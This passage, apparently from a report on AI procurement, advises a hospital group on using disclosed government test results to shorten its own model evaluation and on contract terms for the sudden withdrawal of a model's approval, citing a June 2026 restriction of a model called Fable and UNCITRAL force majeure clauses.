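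Government approval can still shorten a buyer's tests if the buyer can see what it covers. The hospital group would need to know which model version was tested, which safeguards and tools were in place, which subjects the tests covered and what the results were. It could then skip tests whose results don't depend on its own setting and spend the time testing the model with its own leaflets, patients and nurses. If the government announced only that the model had passed a secret benchmark, the group would still have to run all of its tests.

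The contract should also provide for the loss of permission. If the government had withdrawn the model behind the hospital group's system as suddenly as it restricted Fable in June 2026, the group would have had no time to evaluate a successor. Its supplier would probably argue that an order beyond its control excused it from paying damages, and UNCITRAL devotes a chapter to clauses that allow this excuse. The group can accept that excuse for damages and still refuse to pay for a service it isn't receiving. It should also keep enough staff available to answer urgent messages without the system.
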